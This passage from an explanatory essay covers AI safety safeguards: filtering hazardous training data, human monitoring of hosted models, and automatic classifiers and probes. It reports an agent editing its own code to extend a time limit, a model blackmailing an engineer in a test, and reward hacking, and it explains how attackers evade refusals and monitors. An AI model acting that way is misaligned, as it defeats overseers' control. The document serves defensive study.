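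The same gap can be useful for a hosted model, because the operator could keep hazardous reference material in a separate database and give only trusted users' sessions access to it.

### Whether filtering works in larger models

*Deep Ignorance* tested only one model size. Three studies from 2026 trained filtered models at a range of sizes, and all found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models grow.

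Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge while trying to preserve the rest of biology. They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models as small as theirs, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, can't do anything dangerous enough to measure. They filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. Models can learn a lot from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English web pages. A document-level filter has to either keep such fragments or discard everything around them.

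To compare models of different sizes, researchers convert a loss of knowledge into a loss of training. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, define a "compute ratio" for this purpose:

$$\mathrm{CR}(M, D) = \frac{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M, D)\big)}{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M_{\mathrm{BL}}, D)\big)}$$

Here $\ell(M, D)$ is model $M$'s error in predicting text on subject $D$, and $M_{\mathrm{BL}}$ is a baseline model trained on all the data. $L_D^{-1}$ converts a level of error into the number of training steps the baseline took to reach it. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts text on the subject as well as the fully trained baseline does, while a ratio near 0 means it does no better than the baseline did at the start of training.

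Rathi and Radford use a closely related measure, the computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At their largest model size, the unfiltered model needed one seven-thousandth of the computing used for the model with filtered tokens, and about one-thirtieth of that used for the model with whole documents filtered. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Their written answers were mostly useless, and in one the model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

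Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics among the subjects removed. Maiwald and colleagues found it in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text and help biologists predict the effects of mutations. They left all viral proteins out of the training data. As models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins but only 36% as much on viral ones.

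The gap widens as models get larger because unfiltered models improve at the subject much faster than filtered ones. But filtered models still improve, so a growing gap doesn't guarantee that they stay below a given level of dangerous ability.

Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses, or from a handful of examples in its prompt. All of these experiments used models far smaller than the size at which that might happen. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

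### What filtering costs

In an experiment by Rathi and Radford, a model learned to refuse medical questions even though medical tokens had been removed from its training data, contrary to the common objection that a model has to understand a danger in order to decline it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary ones. They suspect that it only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar. It was poor at finer distinctions, such as telling neurology from infectious disease. The objection does hold for the cruder method that *Deep Ignorance* used, which removes whole documents. A model trained on data filtered that way learned the task badly, refusing ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

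Better filters don't help legitimate users who need the filtered knowledge. Vaccine researchers, for example, have little use for a model without virology. Roland and colleagues propose giving each sensitive subject its own small module inside the model. During training, text on that subject updates its module in full and the shared weights only part of the time. Switching the module off then leaves a model much like one trained with the subject filtered out. In principle, a developer could keep the virology module for approved laboratories and publish the weights without it. One such training run provided five different combinations of subjects with a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models. The method also removed the subject far better than filtering did when only some of the hazardous text was labeled, which is more likely in practice. However, Roland and colleagues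 tested only small fine-tuning attacks, of about half a million tokens, and they expect larger ones to recover some of the knowledge.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) goes further and keeps all the dangerous knowledge in the model. The model learns to refuse hazardous requests unless a special marker is present, and only the operator's software can insert the marker. This may suit a hosted service, but it gives up the main advantage of filtering, because the knowledge is still in the weights and anyone who downloads them also controls the software that inserts the marker.

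Whoever chooses what a filter removes could also use it for censorship. *Position* (2026), a paper on alignment methods as tools of censorship, notes that keyword filters can remove specific facts or historical events fairly easily, while removing a viewpoint takes a more sophisticated classifier. Someone who tampers with public data could also shape other developers' models without those developers knowing. The censorship objection is strong, and it applies most to the narrow factual filtering that works best for safety. Developers could answer part of it by publishing what they remove, but a detailed list of weapons material would show people what to look for. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered documents out of caution.

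### Facts, skills and dispositions

Filtering toxic language out of training data has given much less encouraging results than filtering out biology. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained on cleaner text, and then trained to be safe, were sometimes easier to attack than models whose training data included the toxic text. When they ran their own attacks on models from one of these studies, filtering gave no consistent protection against fine-tuning.

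They speculate that the difference depends on what the developer is trying to remove. A scientific fact is precise, and a model learns it from a small number of documents, while rudeness or willingness to go along with a harmful request needs no precise knowledge and can arise from almost any human writing. This explanation fits the other evidence. In the protein experiments, removing particular families of virus mostly affected performance on those families, because the models could not work out one family from the others.

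An experiment by Roland and colleagues with children's stories shows the opposite case. They removed every story on a given theme from the training data and measured how well the model predicted such stories. For stories about a deadline, the compute ratio was 0.65, meaning that a model that had never read one predicted them as well as the baseline did after 65% of its training. Stories about other things contain most of what goes into a story about a deadline.

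Misalignment seems to be a disposition, since a model that blackmails an engineer in a test isn't drawing on rare facts that a developer could delete. Adding good examples may work better than deleting bad ones. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people who work on biosecurity policy, describes research in which extra training documents about well-behaved AI cut a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, though the effect shrank after later training. Kutasov's team found a similar effect using stories about well-behaved AIs. Filtering may still help, since the research described in the explainer also found that extra documents about misbehaving AI made behaviour worse. Rathi and Radford suggest removing stories about misbehaving AI, along with material on how researchers test and monitor models, but they have not tried it.

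### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the problem of hacking

Developers who say they filter for safety rarely publish much about the results. O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the effect. Filtering still varies between developers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes filtering out sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future models.

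When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it published more than most developers do. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's account. As training continued, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data it used midway through training and to security exercises in the later reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

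The company then compared the released model with a version trained with the security data left in. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on, and each model had three attempts at each flaw. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released model on 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had succeeded on 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing the security data therefore cut the new model's gain over Kimi K3 by about a sixth, from 57.5 percentage points to 48.

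One likely reason the effect was so small is that hacking is mostly skilled programming. Finding a flaw means reading code closely and working out how it could go wrong, which is also how programmers fix bugs, and Moonshot kept the training that teaches this. The timing of the removal may also have mattered. According to Maier, K3.1 Pro shares its base with K3, so it probably still has whatever K3 learned about security in the first and longest phase of training. In that case, Kimi tests the effect of teaching a model nothing further about hacking, which is a weaker measure than never teaching it about hacking at all. Moonshot's comparison can't separate the two explanations.

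Outside testing confirms that much of the ability remains. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. The model did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, and was the first open-weight model to reach that level (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Neither model completed the institute's hardest range. As recently as July, K3 had scored 32.2% on a different test, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

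According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It also argues that open models help defenders, such as organisations with old software that rarely gets a security review. The company may well have met its own standard, since AISI found K3.1 Pro level with a closed model released four months earlier. But the standard is relative, so it allows an open model any degree of hacking ability that closed models have already reached.

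## The case for continuous oversight

Moonshot's filtering left Kimi K3.1 Pro with most of its hacking ability. A developer that can't remove a dangerous ability without losing a useful one can still monitor how people use the model, as long as the developer hosts it.

### Detection and prevention

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025) that detection matters more than prevention. He cites a remark by Butler Lampson, a former colleague at Microsoft Research, that a house escapes burglary because of its alarm, not its lock. Barak reasons that someone serious about making a biological or chemical weapon won't give up because a chatbot declines to help, but will turn to public sources, other people and whatever partial help an AI system does give. A trained refusal, like a lock, doesn't alert anyone, so the attempt goes unnoticed unless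 someone reviews the conversation.

A refusal also has to be based on the words of a request, which often don't reveal its purpose. Barak imagines a biology question that 90% of people ask for a good reason and 10% for a bad one. Refusing to answer fails nine honest users for every dishonest one it stops, while answering helps them all. The operator may be able to find out more by reviewing the account's other requests or by checking who the customer is, as banks do.

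Barak also argues that an attacker needs only one success against refusals but has to escape a monitor's notice with every query. The operator can set a low threshold for raising a flag, because a flag doesn't make the model any less useful to honest users. In Barak's account, the only drawback is the resources needed to investigate, which leaves out the harm to privacy.

Barak deliberately states these points without hedges, but still calls prevention essential. A monitor has to recognise harmful requests in unfamiliar forms, just as a model must in order to refuse them, and attackers will try to fool it. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak writes that researchers have not yet fully solved how to make AI systems withstand such attacks.

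### Some illustrative arithmetic

Suppose, for illustration, that each of an attacker's attempts to get past a model's refusals has a 1% chance of success. The chance that 300 attempts all fail is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so the attacker has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Now add a monitor with a 5% chance of catching each attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeds, and suppose that the operator shuts the attacker out for good as soon as that happens. On each attempt, the attacker succeeds unnoticed with probability 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.0095. With probability 0.05 the monitor catches the attempt. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed and the attacker tries again. If $p$ is the chance of success and $d$ the chance of detection, the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds unnoticed is

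$$P = \frac{p(1-d)}{p + d - pd} = \frac{0.0095}{0.0595} \approx 0.16$$

This monitor misses 19 attempts out of 20, yet it cuts the attacker's chance from 95% to about 16%. (The limit of 300 attempts hardly matters here, because the monitor will almost certainly catch anyone who tries that often.)

The result depends on shutting attackers out quickly and keeping them out. An attacker who can make 50 more attempts between being caught and being shut out has about a 50% chance of getting an answer in that time. Someone who opens a new account after each ban, up to ten accounts, has about an 82% chance of succeeding unnoticed on at least one of them.

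Real attempts are also not independent. An attacker who finds a phrasing that the monitor doesn't recognise can use it every time, which puts the chance back near 95%. The first half of the calculation has the same problem, because a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse similar ones. Three hundred variations on one idea may therefore achieve much less than expected from the simple sum.

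The calculation also assumes that a single success does all the harm, so it understates how much oversight helps against long projects that need several. An attacker who needs five separate successes has about an 18% chance of getting them in 300 unwatched attempts, but only about 1 chance in 10,000 of getting all five before the monitor detects the attack. Oversight helps less when one answer or action does all the damage. If an AI agent deletes a company's only copy of a database, banning the user afterwards doesn't bring it back.

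One commenter on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, on the forum LessWrong, agrees that detection matters more but thinks Barak chose the wrong threat. The commenter considers misuse by customers of a hosted model a tiny fraction of the risk from powerful AI, and values detection because catching a scheming AI (one that secretly works against the people in charge of it) would provide useful evidence and might change what organisations do. This seems a good reason to want oversight even where misuse is rare. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so the developer would learn something about all of them from one confirmed case, whereas banning one human attacker doesn't stop the next.

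### How oversight of a deployed system works

Detection protects people only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of violence in ChatGPT. With small changes, the same steps apply to other kinds of misuse and to agents.

1. **Logging.** The operator keeps a record of conversations, or of the tools an agent used and the files it changed.
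2. **Flagging.** Software searches the record for signs of trouble. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Some warning signs appear only across a long conversation or several conversations, so checking one message at a time isn't enough.
3. **Human review.** Trained staff read what the software has flagged, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They dismiss the case, act on it or pass it on for closer review.
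4. **Action.** The operator bans the account, looks for others that belong to the same person and tries to stop new ones. The user can appeal. With an agent, the operator can pause it, withdraw its passwords or shut it down.
5. **Investigation.** Specialists look more closely at the most serious cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.
6. **Repair.** The operator uses what it has learned to retrain the model, adjust the detection software or change the criteria that reviewers apply.

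Blocking software can also act before any person sees the case. The rest of the process depends on staff, and the number of cases can be large. Anthropic (2025) banned about 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, or some 3,800 a day. It received 35,000 appeals in that time and reversed about 1,000 bans. The low number of reversals is weak evidence that few bans were mistaken, because Anthropic judged the appeals itself and most banned users never appealed.

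A case from Canada shows that the process can detect a dangerous person and still fail to prevent harm. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the case in a letter to the country's AI minister. In June 2025, OpenAI's software detected an account that broke the company's rules. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but did not tell the police, because they saw no credible and imminent planning. About a dozen employees had debated whether to act, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Standard. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

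OpenAI discovered the attacker's second ChatGPT account only after the attacker's name became public, because its system for detecting banned users who return had missed it. The logging, flagging and human review had all worked, but the ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not warn anyone outside the company. No one can know whether calling the police would have prevented the attack, but OpenAI would have had nothing to report if its only safeguard had been the model's refusals.

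OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police, because a person planning violence may never mention a target, a method or a date to a chatbot. O'Leary writes that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria.

### Before, during and after an action

The operator or user of an AI agent also has to decide when a person should look at its work. Passi and Singh studied this decision in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary lab work. The research institute Data & Society published their study, *The Oversight Fallacy*, in July 2026.

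Before the agent starts, a person can limit which files and services it may use, cap its spending and require it to ask permission for consequential steps such as deleting files. Requiring approval is the surest protection against irreversible actions, because the agent can't take them until someone agrees. But if a person has to approve everything, the agent saves them little work. Limits can also fail if the agent can change them. Passi and Singh describe an early test of The AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

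Written instructions are another way to control an agent in advance, and the laboratory team argued over how detailed to make them. A long prompt specified steps and file formats, while a short one let the agent choose its own method, which made its wrong assumptions easier to see. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run. The project's supervisor wanted to know whether agents could do the science, and worried that a very detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test.

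A person who watches an AI system while it works can step in before a small error grows. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes this stage as the most consequential because a person can still intervene before the system's output takes effect.

A person overseeing an AI agent needs to know what mistakes to look for. In one laboratory task, an agent had to work out from video when a fruit fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so a scientist can glance at a plot of the two and tell whether the analysis has gone badly wrong. But the plot can still look right when there is a subtler mistake. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame without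 causing an error message.

The laboratory team didn't watch its agents live. Passi and Singh use the plots to show that a good live display would contain a few informative signs rather than a scrolling log of everything the agent does. People might still monitor such a display poorly over several hours, because they tire and come to trust the machine.

Auditing after the work catches problems that don't show in the result. In another task, the agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its numbers were close enough to the right answer to pass the test. When the scientists checked its method, they found that it had measured a single fly and used it to represent the whole group. This method worked only because the fly happened to be typical, and with another fly the answer could have been badly off.

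Audits take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer this question. Asking an agent to explain itself afterwards can't replace reading the messages, because its explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

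Passi and Singh argue that, at every stage, people can intervene usefully only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. For example, a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. Their evidence comes mainly from one laboratory, where the agents made unintentional mistakes and experts had time to check. An agent that hid its actions would be harder to oversee, so their findings probably understate the difficulty.

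### Threats nobody foresaw

Oversight can also reveal dangers that nobody thought of before release. A developer can filter out only the subjects it has identified as dangerous, and it trains refusals mainly on the kinds of request it expects. Barak lists learning from real use among the advantages of detection, because it may expose new risks before they cause large-scale damage. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that drew on more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries, argues that developers need monitoring to find problems as they emerge, because nobody can reasonably expect new systems in a young field to always behave as intended.

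Investigations of banned accounts show some of what monitoring can find. According to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), OpenAI found accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister. Other users posed as law firms, a dating agency and American officials. A developer could have predicted fraud and propaganda in general, but would have had trouble predicting these schemes. Several combined ChatGPT with other tools, such as social media accounts. Many of the individual requests probably looked like ordinary writing tasks, which a model has no reason to refuse.

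Stored records also let an operator apply a new standard to old cases, which is impossible when a safeguard refuses a request without recording it. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that, after the Tumbler Ridge attack, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether the police should see it.

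People can discover some unforeseen threats without continuous oversight. Researchers find new weaknesses by attacking models before release, and victims and police discover some harms without the operator's help. But only the operator's records can show how people use a hosted model in practice, including schemes that haven't yet produced a victim. Someone still has to recognise the threat in those records. The laboratory's log recorded the agent's shortcut with the single fly, but the team would have missed it if they had checked only the result.

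### Human oversight in European law

In the European Commission's current text, *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the Act's other safeguards are applied. The provider can build the means of oversight into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both.

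The people in charge of oversight must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour,
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output,
- interpret that output correctly,
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it has produced, and
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

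For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

These duties vary with the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so the law doesn't require someone to watch every output, but it is meant to prevent oversight in name only. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

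The EDPS gives an example of oversight without authority. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published that July postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the systems covered by Annex I. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same months. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says that Annex III covers standalone systems and Annex I covers AI embedded in products. It also says that the delay gives Europe's standards committee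 time to publish detailed guidance on compliance. Until then, companies have the general duties but little official detail about what effective oversight requires.

The Act also doesn't cover much of what worries Barak. It doesn't treat general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk, though it regulates them in other ways. Article 14 is therefore better suited to overseeing an algorithm that ranks job applicants than to dealing with a chatbot user who is trying to build a weapon.

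### The privacy objection

The most serious objection to continuous oversight is that watching an AI system often means watching the people who use it. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and political views. After the Tumbler Ridge attack, some Canadian politicians called for rules on when AI companies must contact the police. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), by a law professor, argues against lowering the threshold for reporting users to the police. Geist wrote that requiring a company to block certain answers is very different from requiring it to monitor what its users say and report suspicious behaviour. If the threshold is too low, innocent people could face police investigations. The same reasoning would presumably apply to email, text messages and documents stored online.

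Suppose 10 of a service's million users are planning violence, and its software flags 90% of them but also 1% of everyone else. It will flag 9 dangerous users and about 10,000 harmless ones. Staff would have to read the private conversations of more than 1,000 innocent people for each dangerous person they found. Barak is right that a low threshold for flagging users doesn't make the model less useful, but it does mean that more innocent people lose their privacy.

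Operators can limit how much oversight intrudes on users' privacy. OpenAI says its reviewers assess what its software has flagged, have limited access to user information, and work in secure systems under confidentiality rules. This keeps people from reading most users' conversations, but the software still has to scan them. Once the records exist, governments can ask for them. Anthropic says that a US agency can ask it to preserve a user's data for 90 days, and that the government can use national security powers to seek the content of conversations. For 2024, Anthropic reports between 0 and 99 national security letters, orders and directives.

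Companies also have wide discretion over what they pass on. Canadian and American law allow them to disclose personal information to officials in an emergency but don't require it, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026). Geist would require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and report each year how many disclosures they make to governments and police. If those standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones. Geist accepts that companies need to monitor their users and concedes that, in hindsight, a report to the police would have been better than a ban alone. Geist objects to forced reporting at a low threshold, but not to oversight with clear public rules.

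Those rules would also need outside enforcement. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, and the province's attorney general said the company had refused to hand over the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The next month, OpenAI went to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's order for documents related to the shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). A company may have good legal reasons to resist such demands, but users who give up some privacy for safety can't easily tell how well the company uses what it sees. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations settle their right to inspect records before adopting an agent, so that an investigation doesn't depend on the supplier's goodwill.

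Barak concedes that monitoring and privacy are in tension, and warns that governments could use AI to watch and control whole populations. He suggests, among other things, developing models that run on the user's own device. That would keep conversations private, but the operator couldn't monitor them, so the model would have to rely on safeguards that work unattended.

The privacy objection is weaker when a company monitors an agent working in its own systems. The company can log which files the agent opened and which commands it ran without reading anyone's private thoughts, although the logs may contain personal data about customers and staff. Privacy is therefore a stronger reason to limit monitoring of personal chatbots than to leave autonomous agents unmonitored.

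## The case for automatic safeguards with people behind them

An automatic safeguard on the host's servers can stop a harmful conversation without anyone reading it. It can cut off an answer while the model is still writing it, at any hour and for any number of users. People still write the rules, review the alarms and fix the software when someone gets past it, but they don't have to approve each request.

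Automatic safeguards with people behind them fall between unattended protection and continuous oversight. Unlike trained refusals, they work only if the host keeps the software running and holds the only copy of the weights.

### Classifiers trained on a written list

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built such a safeguard to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer first writes a list of permitted and forbidden content. (The paper calls this list a constitution, but it is separate from the one that describes Claude's character.) The list for chemical weapons, for example, permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

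A model without refusal training then writes example requests and answers for each category. Software translates and rewords the examples and adds known jailbreak techniques. The team fine-tunes two language models on the results and on harmless text. One reads the user's request, and the other estimates, after every token of the answer, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. When the estimate passes a set threshold, the host stops the answer. If a new threat emerges, the developer can update the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

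Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 per successful report. To win outright, they needed a universal bypass, a single approach that got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. About 183 people took an active part, for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none of them found one. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

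The prototype was far too strict to sell, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. This version cut the success rate of a large set of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%. With a list covering all four kinds of weapon, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic, which customers could tolerate. By 2025 the prototype had survived determined attacks by the bounty hunters, but they never attacked the improved version.

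### Screening everything at low cost

Further testing showed that some harmful answers looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the older pair of classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the request and the answer together. It worked better but cost 50% more to run.

To reduce computation, the developer added a smaller classifier that checks all traffic first and passes anything suspicious to the larger one. A false alarm at this stage leads only to a second check, so the developer can set the first classifier to flag even mildly suspicious traffic. In the final version, the first classifier is a probe, which reads a model's internal activity as the model runs. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

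The table shows four successive versions of the design. In it, a "serious flaw" means an attack that got detailed enough answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Serious flaws found | Attempts by testers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
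| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The most impressive result is the lower running cost. The newest version adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the oldest added about a quarter, as its 2025 counterpart did. The newest version also refused only about one query in 2,000 (0.05%) during a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% from 2025, but the improvement looks much smaller against the 0.073% in their own comparison.

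Their claim that the final version is also the hardest to defeat rests on very few discovered flaws. If it were as weak as the two-stage version, testers would have found an average of 1.7 serious flaws in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding one or none would have been about half. Even at the oldest version's rate, that chance would have been about 12%. The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that the system became much cheaper to run without becoming noticeably easier to beat.

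No tester in the bounty programme found a universal bypass of the final version in roughly 1,700 hours. None had found one for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A bounty programme's failure to find a bypass is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks of the kind that had troubled the oldest version of the classifier. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. An attacker might therefore get a wrong answer, which is a serious problem for someone who lacks the expertise to check it. But the gap between the two scores suggests that other attacks could lower accuracy less, as Cunningham and colleagues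 acknowledge.

### Probes

A probe does a little extra arithmetic on the numbers that make up a model's internal activity. The host already computes those numbers to generate an answer, so running a probe takes thousands of times less computation than having a second language model read the text.

Teaching a probe to judge an answer before it is complete takes some care. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer and a harmless one may open with the same sentence. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for that sentence towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by concentrating on the places where the probe is most confident of harm:

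$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y,\, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

$y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score at token $t$, averaged over the last 16 tokens. The function $\sigma$ converts the score to a probability, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}$ is a penalty that grows as the probability moves away from the correct label. A lower $\tau$ concentrates training more on the highest scores. Training gives almost no weight to a harmless opening and a lot to a confident false alarm.

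Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard for any classifier to identify because a security student and a criminal may ask nearly the same question. Google DeepMind has since used the findings to put probes into the public versions of Gemini.

The simplest probe scores every token in the prompt and takes the average:

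$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} x_j$$

In this formula, $x_j$ is the model's internal activity at token $j$, $w$ is a list of learned weights, and $n$ is the number of tokens. The average works badly on long prompts. A 100-token harmful request makes up one part in 9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, and this probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts.

The team's preferred probe looks at ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result. In simplified form, it computes

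$$f(S) = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

where $v_j$ is the score for token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is a learned measure of how much that token matters. It missed only 3% of the attacks in long prompts and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Going further in this direction can ruin a probe. One variant that searched for the highest-scoring individual tokens missed none of these attacks, but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

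Kramár and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, classify the same prompts. Their overall measure of error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Flash's error was slightly lower than the probe's, at 2.0% against 2.6%, but it cost more than 10,000 times as much. Using the probe for the clear cases and sending only the doubtful ones to Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of its cost, though the uncertainty around these figures is wide.

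The probe did much worse when attackers disguised what they wanted. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that another AI model had rewritten to hide their purpose. Flash missed 14% and 21% of the same attacks, respectively. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. They also tested only users' prompts, so their results don't show how well a probe would catch a harmful answer.

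Probes can also look for misconduct by the model. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model cheats to score well on a task. The paper is from Goodfire, a company that sells tools for studying models' internals. Such methods are becoming more important because models' written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

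A probe detects only what its developers have trained it to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more flexible method, which translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model describes the activity in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the original activity from that description. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

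Lindsey writes that Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating internal activity, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason for caution may be that the training method rewards descriptions that help the second copy reconstruct the numbers and doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. An auditor has time to do this, but a monitor that must decide immediately whether to stop a model usually doesn't.

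### Stopping a running job

An agent can do harm over several hours without writing any single answer that a classifier would block, so the host also needs a way to stop the whole job. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a combination of alignment training, isolation, blocking software and monitoring. So that it can act on an alarm, the company has built a central system that tracks the models running on its research computers. According to *Control Room*, the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the output also stops if the system itself breaks down.

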